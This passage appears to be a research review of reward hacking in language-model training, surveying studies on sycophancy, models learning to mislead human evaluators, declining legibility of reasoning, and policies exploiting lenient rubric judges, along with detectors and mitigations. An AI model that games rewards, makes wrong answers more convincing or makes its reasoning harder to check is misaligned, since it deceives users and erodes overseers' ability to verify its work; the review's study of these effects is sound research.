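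If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit, then true quality rises without limit as β shrinks. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama model with an open reward model, Starling 7B, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have increased reward by only about 0.02 points and KL by more than 13 nats. Infinite rewards for almost no KL therefore look unlikely with reward models of this kind, although Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. Ordinary reversals can happen without such extreme rewards, as in the example above, where the superb corrections have a top score of 5.

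*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for families of selection rules that meet certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation pressure grows, so if it rises and then falls, it can't recover. Two newer papers try to locate this turning point. *Whether or Where?* (2026) estimates how true quality varies with score rank within a pool of candidates, which requires correct labels for a sample of them. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value statistics to decide when to stop sampling. On datasets where reward hacking occurred, its stopping rule beat standard best-of-n and needed less computation.

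### Testing the rule on agreement

To find out how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used questions where the user leans towards a wrong answer. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the team generated 64 answers with the model told to support the user's view and 64 with it told to put accuracy first. Open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the answers.

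The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the largest did no better here than the smallest.

The team then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-n with a different policy. As n grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher, and fell on the rest. A single curve averaged over all the prompts would have hidden both trends.

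This is good evidence for the rule, but the test was less demanding than it may seem, because the theorem would have guaranteed the direction under weak pressure if the team had measured the gap on the policy's own answers. The experiment's main new findings were that answers another model wrote to order could stand in for the policy's own, and that the average gap still predicted the direction at larger n. The team also found more agreement in a PPO-tuned model than in the model it was trained from, but they used an existing public pair of models, so this is weaker evidence about the rewards they had measured.

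It is less clear that agreement itself earned the extra reward. An instruction to support the user probably also produces warmer answers with fewer hedges, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. For predicting direction this makes no difference, because the covariance rule applies whether the reward model responds to agreement or to warmth. For repairing the reward it matters a lot. (The same theory yields a formula for a penalty on agreement.)

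The gap can come from the people who compared the answers. If a reward model fits their choices perfectly, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. This average can be negative even when they prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mildly pleasant and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is blatantly false and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the log-odds are +0.41 for the pleasant answers and −4.60 for the blatant ones, which average to −0.09. Agreement therefore falls at first. As β falls and the optimisation pressure grows, the blatant answers become rarer, so their decline reduces agreement less, while the pleasant ones keep becoming more common relative to corrections. Once β drops below about 10, agreement is above its starting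 level.

### When features compete for room

In the cases so far, a feature has fallen because the higher-scoring answers happened to have less of it. A feature can also fall because another feature takes up its space. In a 200-word reply, a second worked example may leave no room for the warning that the method fails for negative numbers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this kind of competition. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, a proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources prevent all the attributes from increasing at once. They prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy score, so the state would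 not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. People value the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only the first two. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the optimiser shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when every attribute is 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are 7.1 and the other two are zero. The early gains are real because the system started with too little revenue and engagement, and shifting resources towards them increased the total until all four attributes were equal.

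A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually does unlimited damage. The first condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. The first condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns and costs and benefits add up across attributes. A rating with a minimum of 1 out of 10 cannot fall without limit, so the first theorem is more relevant to feature curves. Even the first theorem describes the end point of unrestricted optimisation, and optimisation with a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling with a modest n stops well before that point.

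*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) takes an older version of the argument from the economics of employment contracts and applies it to language models. In its analysis, a language model divides a fixed budget of effort among dimensions of quality. Each dimension has a distortion index, which is the ratio of the weight that drives the model's behaviour to the weight that people would give that dimension. Dimensions outside the evaluation have the lowest index and get less effort than they should.

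They also claim that a dimension gets too much effort whenever its ratio is above 1. This can't be right in general, because the budget is fixed and effort depends on how a dimension's ratio compares with the others. If the reward overvalues one dimension by 10% and another tenfold, the first will lose effort to the second. "Less than it should" means less than under ideal weights, not less than in the base policy. An omitted feature can rise throughout training and still end up lower than people would want, so the theorem doesn't predict a falling curve.

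A proxy can also cause harm when it includes everything people value but weights it wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers people who value 2a + b and a proxy that counts a + 2b. The optimiser gives up too much a for b. If a² + b² can be at most 100, optimising the proxy gives people a value of 17.9, when 22.4 was possible.

The covariance rule often predicts that an omitted feature will rise when the resource limit predicts that it will fall. Both can be right at different stages of optimisation, as a small model shows. Suppose answers differ in how much care went into them, c, and in how that care is divided between detail and accuracy, s. Detail is c + s, accuracy is c − s, and the reward counts only detail. If c and s are independent, the covariance of accuracy with the reward is the variance of c minus the variance of s. When c has a variance of 1 and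 s has a variance of 0.5, the covariance is +0.5, so accuracy rises even though the reward omits it. But if care has an upper limit, strong optimisation leaves mostly careful answers, and c varies less. Once the variance of c has dropped to 0.2, with that of s still at 0.5, the covariance is −0.3 and accuracy starts to fall.

Features are therefore more likely to rise together when the base policy writes one-word answers, as Go and colleagues' base policy often did, than when it already writes careful answers.

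### Predicting changes before training

The rule needs only the base policy's answers and their scores, so one can apply it before training starts. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robots, using reward models that score camera images of the robot at work. In one task, a robot had to open the middle drawer. The reward model Robometer gave an average score of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to attempts that opened the wrong drawer, and 0.32 to all attempts together. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored above the overall average, so under the rule both should become more common. Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training instead on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same.

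In another task, the robot had to stack a target cube and ignore a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the decoy's score with the target's instead of with the overall average. In one arrangement, the decoy scored 0.67 and the target 0.55, so they predicted that decoy stacks would increase. Training raised them from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, they predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero.

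All nine predictions held, including seven made before training. This is stronger support than the test on agreement provides, because it involved full reinforcement learning and a control with a correct reward. The predictions still required someone to work out which outcomes compete. The theorem also assumes the policy can adjust the probability of every answer separately, while a neural network that has learned to choose by position may only be able to change these probabilities in groups.

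Reinforcement learning also departs from the ideal policy when good answers are rare. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In their simplest case, the push towards an answer is its probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the policy's current average. A mediocre answer with a probability of 40% and an advantage of 0.1 gets a push of 0.04, while an excellent answer with a probability of 0.1% and an advantage of 1 gets a push of 0.001. The mediocre answer's lead over the excellent one therefore grows, and Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around such mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. Under the ideal policy, the excellent answer gains on the mediocre one from the start.

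The rare, high-scoring answers that reverse a curve at n = 256 may therefore have no visible effect in a PPO run from the same base policy, or may take effect much later. Shang and colleagues' guarantee that rare answers hardly matter assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, and it weakens as training continues. In a real training run, the base policy's covariances predict the early part of a feature curve better than the rest.

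## Which features have moved when chat models were tuned?

Experiments on the same feature can disagree when their base policies or prompts differ, and those on agreement with the user do.

### Agreement with the user

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open checkpoints (versions of a model saved at successive stages of training) from five model families. The checkpoints included pretrained models, models after imitation training, models after preference optimisation, and released versions. Pretrained models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected to it, while every later checkpoint did so to some degree. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later models dropped firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

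Some of the later checkpoints had been through imitation training only, so reward optimisation can't be the only source of this behaviour. Someone who compared just the first and last checkpoints might have attributed all of it to the reward.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked three forms of sycophancy while they optimised against the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. In biased feedback, the model judges an argument more favourably if the user says they like it. In answer sycophancy, the model's accuracy shifts when the user mentions a tentative belief. In mimicry, the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the model's analysis repeats the mistake.

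For best-of-n, the team drew 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and raised n from 1 to 32, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats. Answer sycophancy and mimicry both fell. But mimicry and biased feedback both rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The preference model was the same, but the starting policy, the prompts and the algorithm all differed, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them reversed the direction of mimicry. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

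Best-of-n sampling with the original preference model reduced two forms of sycophancy, but by less than the available answers allowed. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before each conversation, the preference model consistently selected less sycophantic answers from the same pool.

They measured that shortfall by sampling 4,096 answers to each of 266 common misconceptions from a policy prompted to agree with the user. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that the Claude 2 preference model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An oracle that always prefers a truthful answer would still have returned a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, so about a quarter of these misconceptions must have had no truthful answer among the samples. The other 50 percentage points come from the preference model scoring a sycophantic answer above the truthful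 ones available.

The preference model may not have been rewarding agreement as such. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, but usually scored a correction with an explanation higher still. On the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic answer beat the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction but, like the preference model, did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

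*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer reward models, including the one then leading a standard benchmark, and still found a bias towards sycophantic answers.

### Relevance, factuality and completeness

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studied features that were named parts of the reward, as sycophancy never was for Claude 2. The policy was T5-large, a small Google model, which answered factual questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked the errors in its answers, and the team trained three reward models on those marks. One scored each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another scored each sentence for false or unverifiable claims, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness. The team then used PPO to train the policy to maximise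 a weighted sum of these scores.

The team fixed the weights on factuality at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3, and varied the weight on relevance. In the table, relevance and factuality are the shares of text that the reward models classified as error-free. Completeness is a score with an arbitrary zero.

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
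| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 |

In the bottom row, relevance fell well below its starting level, although the reward still favoured it. With a weight of 0.4 on relevance, completeness fell instead, although its own weight was positive and had not changed. Wu and colleagues compare this conflict between relevance and completeness to the one between precision and recall. Background from the passages makes an answer more complete and is usually accurate because the model copies it, but the relevance model tends to mark it as irrelevant. Answers in the bottom row were nearly 50% longer than those in the second row.

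Removing one reward model at a time had larger effects. Without the factuality reward, factuality on the development set dropped from 0.735 to 0.640, while relevance rose from 0.514 to 0.716. The model answered directly and often made things up. Without the relevance reward, the answers nearly doubled in length as the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the completeness reward, completeness still rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.123.

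With all three rewards in place, relevance rose for about 250 training steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose. Factuality rose throughout. Stopping at step 250 would have shown the opposite trade-off between relevance and completeness from the one seen at the end of the run.

All these figures come from the reward models that the policy was optimised against, and the relevance model agrees with human labels only about 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues also had people mark errors in answers to 200 test questions. With the relevance weight at 0.3, tuning clearly reduced factual errors, and made answers more complete in 23% of comparisons and less complete in 11.5%. Tuning made little or no difference to relevance. These results fit the third row quite well.

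They also tuned the same policy against an ordinary preference model. Factuality rose to 0.781 and completeness to 0.101, while relevance fell to 0.482. Human annotators found fewer factual errors but more irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. Tuning against a single preference score produced the same kind of trade-off as tuning against the weighted sum, although nobody had chosen this trade-off. The models are old and small, so I trust the pattern more than the size of the changes.

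### Approval, persuasion and correctness

In 2026, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tuned Llama 3.1 to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They used PPO and a preference model trained on general chat comparisons, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Their post for ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presents this as a challenge to a well-known result on the same questions.

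In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B to answer questions, once against a general preference model and once against a task-specific one. They also tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write programs, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests. Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after tuning, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. In all three experiments, correctness barely changed, but evaluators approved more of the outputs and made more mistakes in judging them.

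| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preference model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific preference model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after tuning, so harder problems can't explain the increase. The tuned model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing.

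Chandna and colleagues found two serious problems in the code for the story questions. It cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the policy could not have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. It also left the story out of the preference models' input, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the tuned policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

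Their corrected run used a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full story for both the policy and the preference model. When they kept the newer model but put the two problems back, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story made most of the difference. They say reward hacking had already disappeared in this version, meaning that accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Under a broader definition, a rising reward with flat accuracy would still count as reward hacking.

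Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the post, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the story from the preference model because people short of time can't check a long article either. This is a fair description of much human feedback, but their own evaluators could see the passage, so the preference model had less information than the people it stood in for.

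Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific preference model. The programming experiment has milder problems. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the prompt, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. The human error rates are therefore still good evidence that optimising against a reward that can't check correctness makes wrong answers more convincing, but poor evidence about rewards that can check it. When Wen and colleagues optimised for true correctness in a control experiment, correctness rose and the model misled people far less often.

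*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that satisfaction rose while honesty fell. After RLHF, more than 80% of one model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

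Stated confidence and factual accuracy both stayed at their starting levels when Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tuned Llama 3.2 3B for 600 steps of GRPO in the version of their experiment without a length penalty. They used one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, all of which preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge. A likely reason that stated confidence still did not rise is that Fein and colleagues had added the hedges themselves, while the policy's own answers to a question may hardly have differed in how confident they sounded.

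### Legibility

The programs in Wen's experiment also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Researchers use the term *legibility* for how easily a reader can follow a solution and catch its errors. A loss of legibility is worrying for developers who rely on people or weaker models to check a stronger model's work.

Much recent training rewards only a correct final answer and does not directly reward the reasoning that leads to it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of its reasoning. To measure *sufficiency*, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o mini to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if both attempts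 gave the same answer. To measure *causal importance*, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and measured how much the model's probability for its final answer changed.

Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance on 19. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a matrix task, for instance, accuracy went up while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the written reasoning probably contributed little to accuracy.

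The decline was avoidable. A small amount of imitation training on good reasoning beforehand raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy, but this makes them optimisation targets, so they can no longer serve as independent checks.

No person read the reasoning in that experiment. The most direct evidence on human readers comes from Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used PPO to train a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths, again rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, solved the same problem several times, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. They judged solutions from the starting model reliably, but became slower and less accurate with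 solutions from 3,000 and then 7,000 steps into training. The decline was worst on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

Some of this must be due to length alone, given the 45-second limit. But length is evidently a poor measure of legibility. Qwen's reasoning became less useful to a checker by leaving steps out, whereas the solutions here grew longer. Yu and colleagues found that sufficiency tended to improve as reasoning got longer.

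To restore legibility, Kirchner and colleagues trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the larger model in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that did so. They trained a new verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle. By the end, contractors could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the starting model's. A verifier about a thousandth the size of the larger model worked, but one of equal size left the solutions hard to read.

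The helpful solutions were less accurate than those of the model trained for correctness alone, roughly 60% against 80%, a gap that the team called a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found an even larger gap with Llama 2 7B, 22.3% against 57.0%. They then removed it by having one model solve the problem and a second, trained against a verifier, rewrite the solution so that it was easy to check. Accuracy with this method was 56.9%. They ran no tests with people, and a clear rewrite does not necessarily show how the first model reached its solution. But the tax looks avoidable for a reader who only wants to check the answer.

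In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that rewarding only correct answers places no limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from human language, whereas imitation training does limit it. In their experiments, drift appeared mainly on new kinds of task, where training could not just draw out what the base model already did. Separate runs from the same model on the same data drifted in different ways, so a model from one run may be unable to read the reasoning of a model from another.

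Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the achievable reward, and suggest that at the frontier developers can't improve the monitoring of reasoning without hurting performance. I don't think the theorem supports this suggestion. It measures drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, counting reasoning and answer together. This divergence grows without limit as a model stops making human mistakes. Suppose people solve a problem correctly half the time, and a model reproduces their correct solutions word for word 99.9% of the time. Its drift is about 2.8 nats, though every sentence is ordinary human prose. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts as language drift.

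Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two weak models partial reasoning from 12 open reasoning models and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. More accurate reasoning models tended to produce less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. The reasoning models differ in size, data and training method, so the correlation can't show what optimisation did to any of them.

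### Directions and conditions

| Feature | Direction | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping an answer when the user objects | Up | Five open model families, all stages after pretraining, including imitation training |
| Answer sycophancy | Down | Claude 1.3 (helpful-only), best-of-n up to 32, Claude 2 preference model |
| Mimicry of the user's mistakes | Down | Same best-of-n experiment |
| Mimicry of the user's mistakes | Up | Reinforcement learning of Claude 2, same preference model |
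| Biased feedback | Up | Reinforcement learning of Claude 2 |
| Relevance | Up, level or down | T5-large, PPO, relevance weight of 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2 |
| Factuality | Up | T5-large, all three weightings; down without a factuality reward |
| Completeness | Down or up | T5-large; down at a relevance weight of 0.4, up at 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Human approval | Up 6 to 14 points | Llama 2 7B and a DeepSeek coding model, PPO, rewards with little or no ability to check correctness |
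| Acceptance of wrong outputs | Up 18 to 24 points | Same experiments |
| Correctness | Roughly level | Same experiments |
| Correctness | Up 23 points | Llama 3.1, PPO, policy and preference model both given the full story |
| Misleading language | Up | One model before and after RLHF, Marketplace benchmark |
| Stated confidence | Level | Llama 3.2 3B, 600 steps of GRPO, no length penalty |
| Sufficiency of reasoning | Down on 17 of 40 tasks | Qwen2.5-3B, reward for correct answers only |
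| Causal importance of reasoning | Down on 19 of 40 tasks | Same experiment |
| Legibility to people | Down | GPT-4 family model, PPO, reward for correct answers only |
| Legibility to people | Back to its starting level | Same family, reward for correct answers that also convince a small verifier |

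## What happens when the reward is a list of criteria?

Wu and colleagues could track relevance, factuality and completeness through training because each had its own score in the reward. Rubric-based reinforcement learning extends this idea to dozens of features. Each prompt has its own rubric, often with 20 or 30 criteria, and a language model judges which ones an answer meets. Developers use the method for tasks that have no answer key, such as giving medical advice or explaining a research field.

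### From a list to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

R = [ Σ w·g (desirable criteria) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (undesirable criteria) ] / Σ |w|,

where w is a criterion's weight, negative for something undesirable, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. Advising urgent care for a baby under three months has a weight of 5, listing at least three warning signs has a weight of 3, and recommending aspirin has a weight of −2. An answer that advises urgent care, lists two warning signs and leaves out aspirin earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

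Each criterion is a feature, but criteria about a baby's fever don't apply to a question about kidney stones. So researchers plot a feature curve by grouping criteria of the same kind, such as those that require safety advice, and tracking the share that the answers meet.

A high reward can mislead because the judge credits an answer with meeting criteria that it fails, or because the rubric omits something readers care about. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the judge's errors by having stronger judges apply the same rubrics to the same answers. They looked for omissions by having those stronger judges compare answers without a rubric.

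### Credit that stronger judges reject

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt (16 here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded answers from checkpoints 25 steps apart.

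The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Suppose the training judge starts to credit three more criteria between two checkpoints, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members accept the first and reject the second, but they disagree on the third. Only the second counts as exploitation, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. A criterion that the judge wrongly credited at both checkpoints would not count, because the policy gained nothing new from it.

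With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept rising, while the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small policies. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

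The trend in these figures is more informative than the level, because the rate could be well above zero even if the policy had stopped changing. The policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so some criteria gain or lose credit by chance, and mistaken credits probably come and go more often than correct ones. However, the rate could also rise because real improvements ran out while mistaken credits continued at the same pace.

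HealthBench, an outside benchmark from OpenAI, supports the team's interpretation that the weak judge did harm. It consists of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25%, but their published scores give 19%. Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

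GPT-4o mini scored only a few points below the other judges when Mahmoud and colleagues compared them all with medical and science experts. On macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally, GPT-4o mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and panel members scored 79 to 81. But GPT-4o mini was more lenient. Before training, it credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria against the panel's majority, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Training reinforces whatever earns undeserved credit, so lenient mistakes do more damage than an overall accuracy figure suggests.

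The expert labels also cast some doubt on the strong-judge results. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so part of the 15–28% exploitation may be panel errors.

To see how the judges wrongly gave credit, the team had GPT-5.4 describe each of 53,447 such errors in a sentence and had a smaller model sort the descriptions.

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion that asked for several things, such as two symptoms when the criterion required three.
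- In 34.6%, it credited something the answer had only implied, or accepted a claim without the explanation that the criterion required.
- In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific claim.

The partial credits went against the judge's instructions, which were to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part. GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many mistaken credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind of mistake barely differed between judges or during training. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might therefore help with either judge, though it would not address vague matching.

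### How soon a policy finds a judge's weakness

A real judge has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The feature was a set of particular words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise or a fixed three-part format. The ordinary judge's score without the bonus serves as a reference, although that judge is also a language model with its own biases.

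The team dated the start of hacking to the step when the bonus was contributing noticeably to the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. Hacking appeared in six of eight runs. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that the ordinary judge scored above 0.5.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
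|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Warm phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, hacking began later for features with lower odds ratios. The covariance rule predicts this order, though three runs per task aren't strong evidence. If answers that praise themselves are otherwise 0.2 points worse, a 0.5-point bonus gives them a net advantage of only 0.3. The rule also predicts slow growth for a feature that the base policy rarely produces. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains the two runs without hacking, which rewarded warm phrases in instruction following and the three-part format in medical advice.

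Once hacking had begun, the share of responses with the exploited feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly. When asked for each feature, the base policy produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time, so it probably had to learn the format before it could exploit it.

The planted preferences damaged performance. Ordinary rubric training raised the medical policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with a bonus for self-praise the score ended at 36.1. In the instruction-following runs, Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, would have been little help in detecting the damage. The self-praising policy scored 10.5 on it, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus.

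Wang and colleagues offer a way to detect hacking but not to prevent it. Their detector is a language-model agent that reads the training logs, compares early answers with late ones, and searches for the step at which a shortcut became established. It has no access to the reference score. The best version's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors that checked 16 evenly spaced steps missed the hacking in three of those runs.

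### Dropping criteria or stopping early

In an ordinary rubric reward, the same criteria count at every step, and many of them, such as "uses clear language", recur across prompts. A policy that finds an easy way to satisfy one of these can gain reward from it throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the reward less stable by removing a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. All answers to a prompt are still scored on the same reduced list, so GRPO can compare them fairly.

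To measure hacking, two judges graded answers every 20 steps. GPT-4o mini was also the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a stronger one. The test prompts and their rubrics were not used in training. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy in medicine peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

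These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the later decline and barely changed the peaks. The improvement was substantial in science, but in medicine it was close to the variation between runs. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with 50% dropout scored 26.2 in medicine, against 23.2 with the full rubric, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1. Most of the other comparisons rest on single runs.

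The theory behind dropout is suggestive at best. For example, one answer might lead its group by four points because of a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another because of four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average two points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore leaves the average push towards a single-criterion shortcut as strong as before but makes it less steady. Yang and colleagues treat the idea that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

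Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raised the stronger judge's score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and it becomes a 1.1-point loss if the earlier pair of runs is compared instead. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, and scored 27.0 in medicine.

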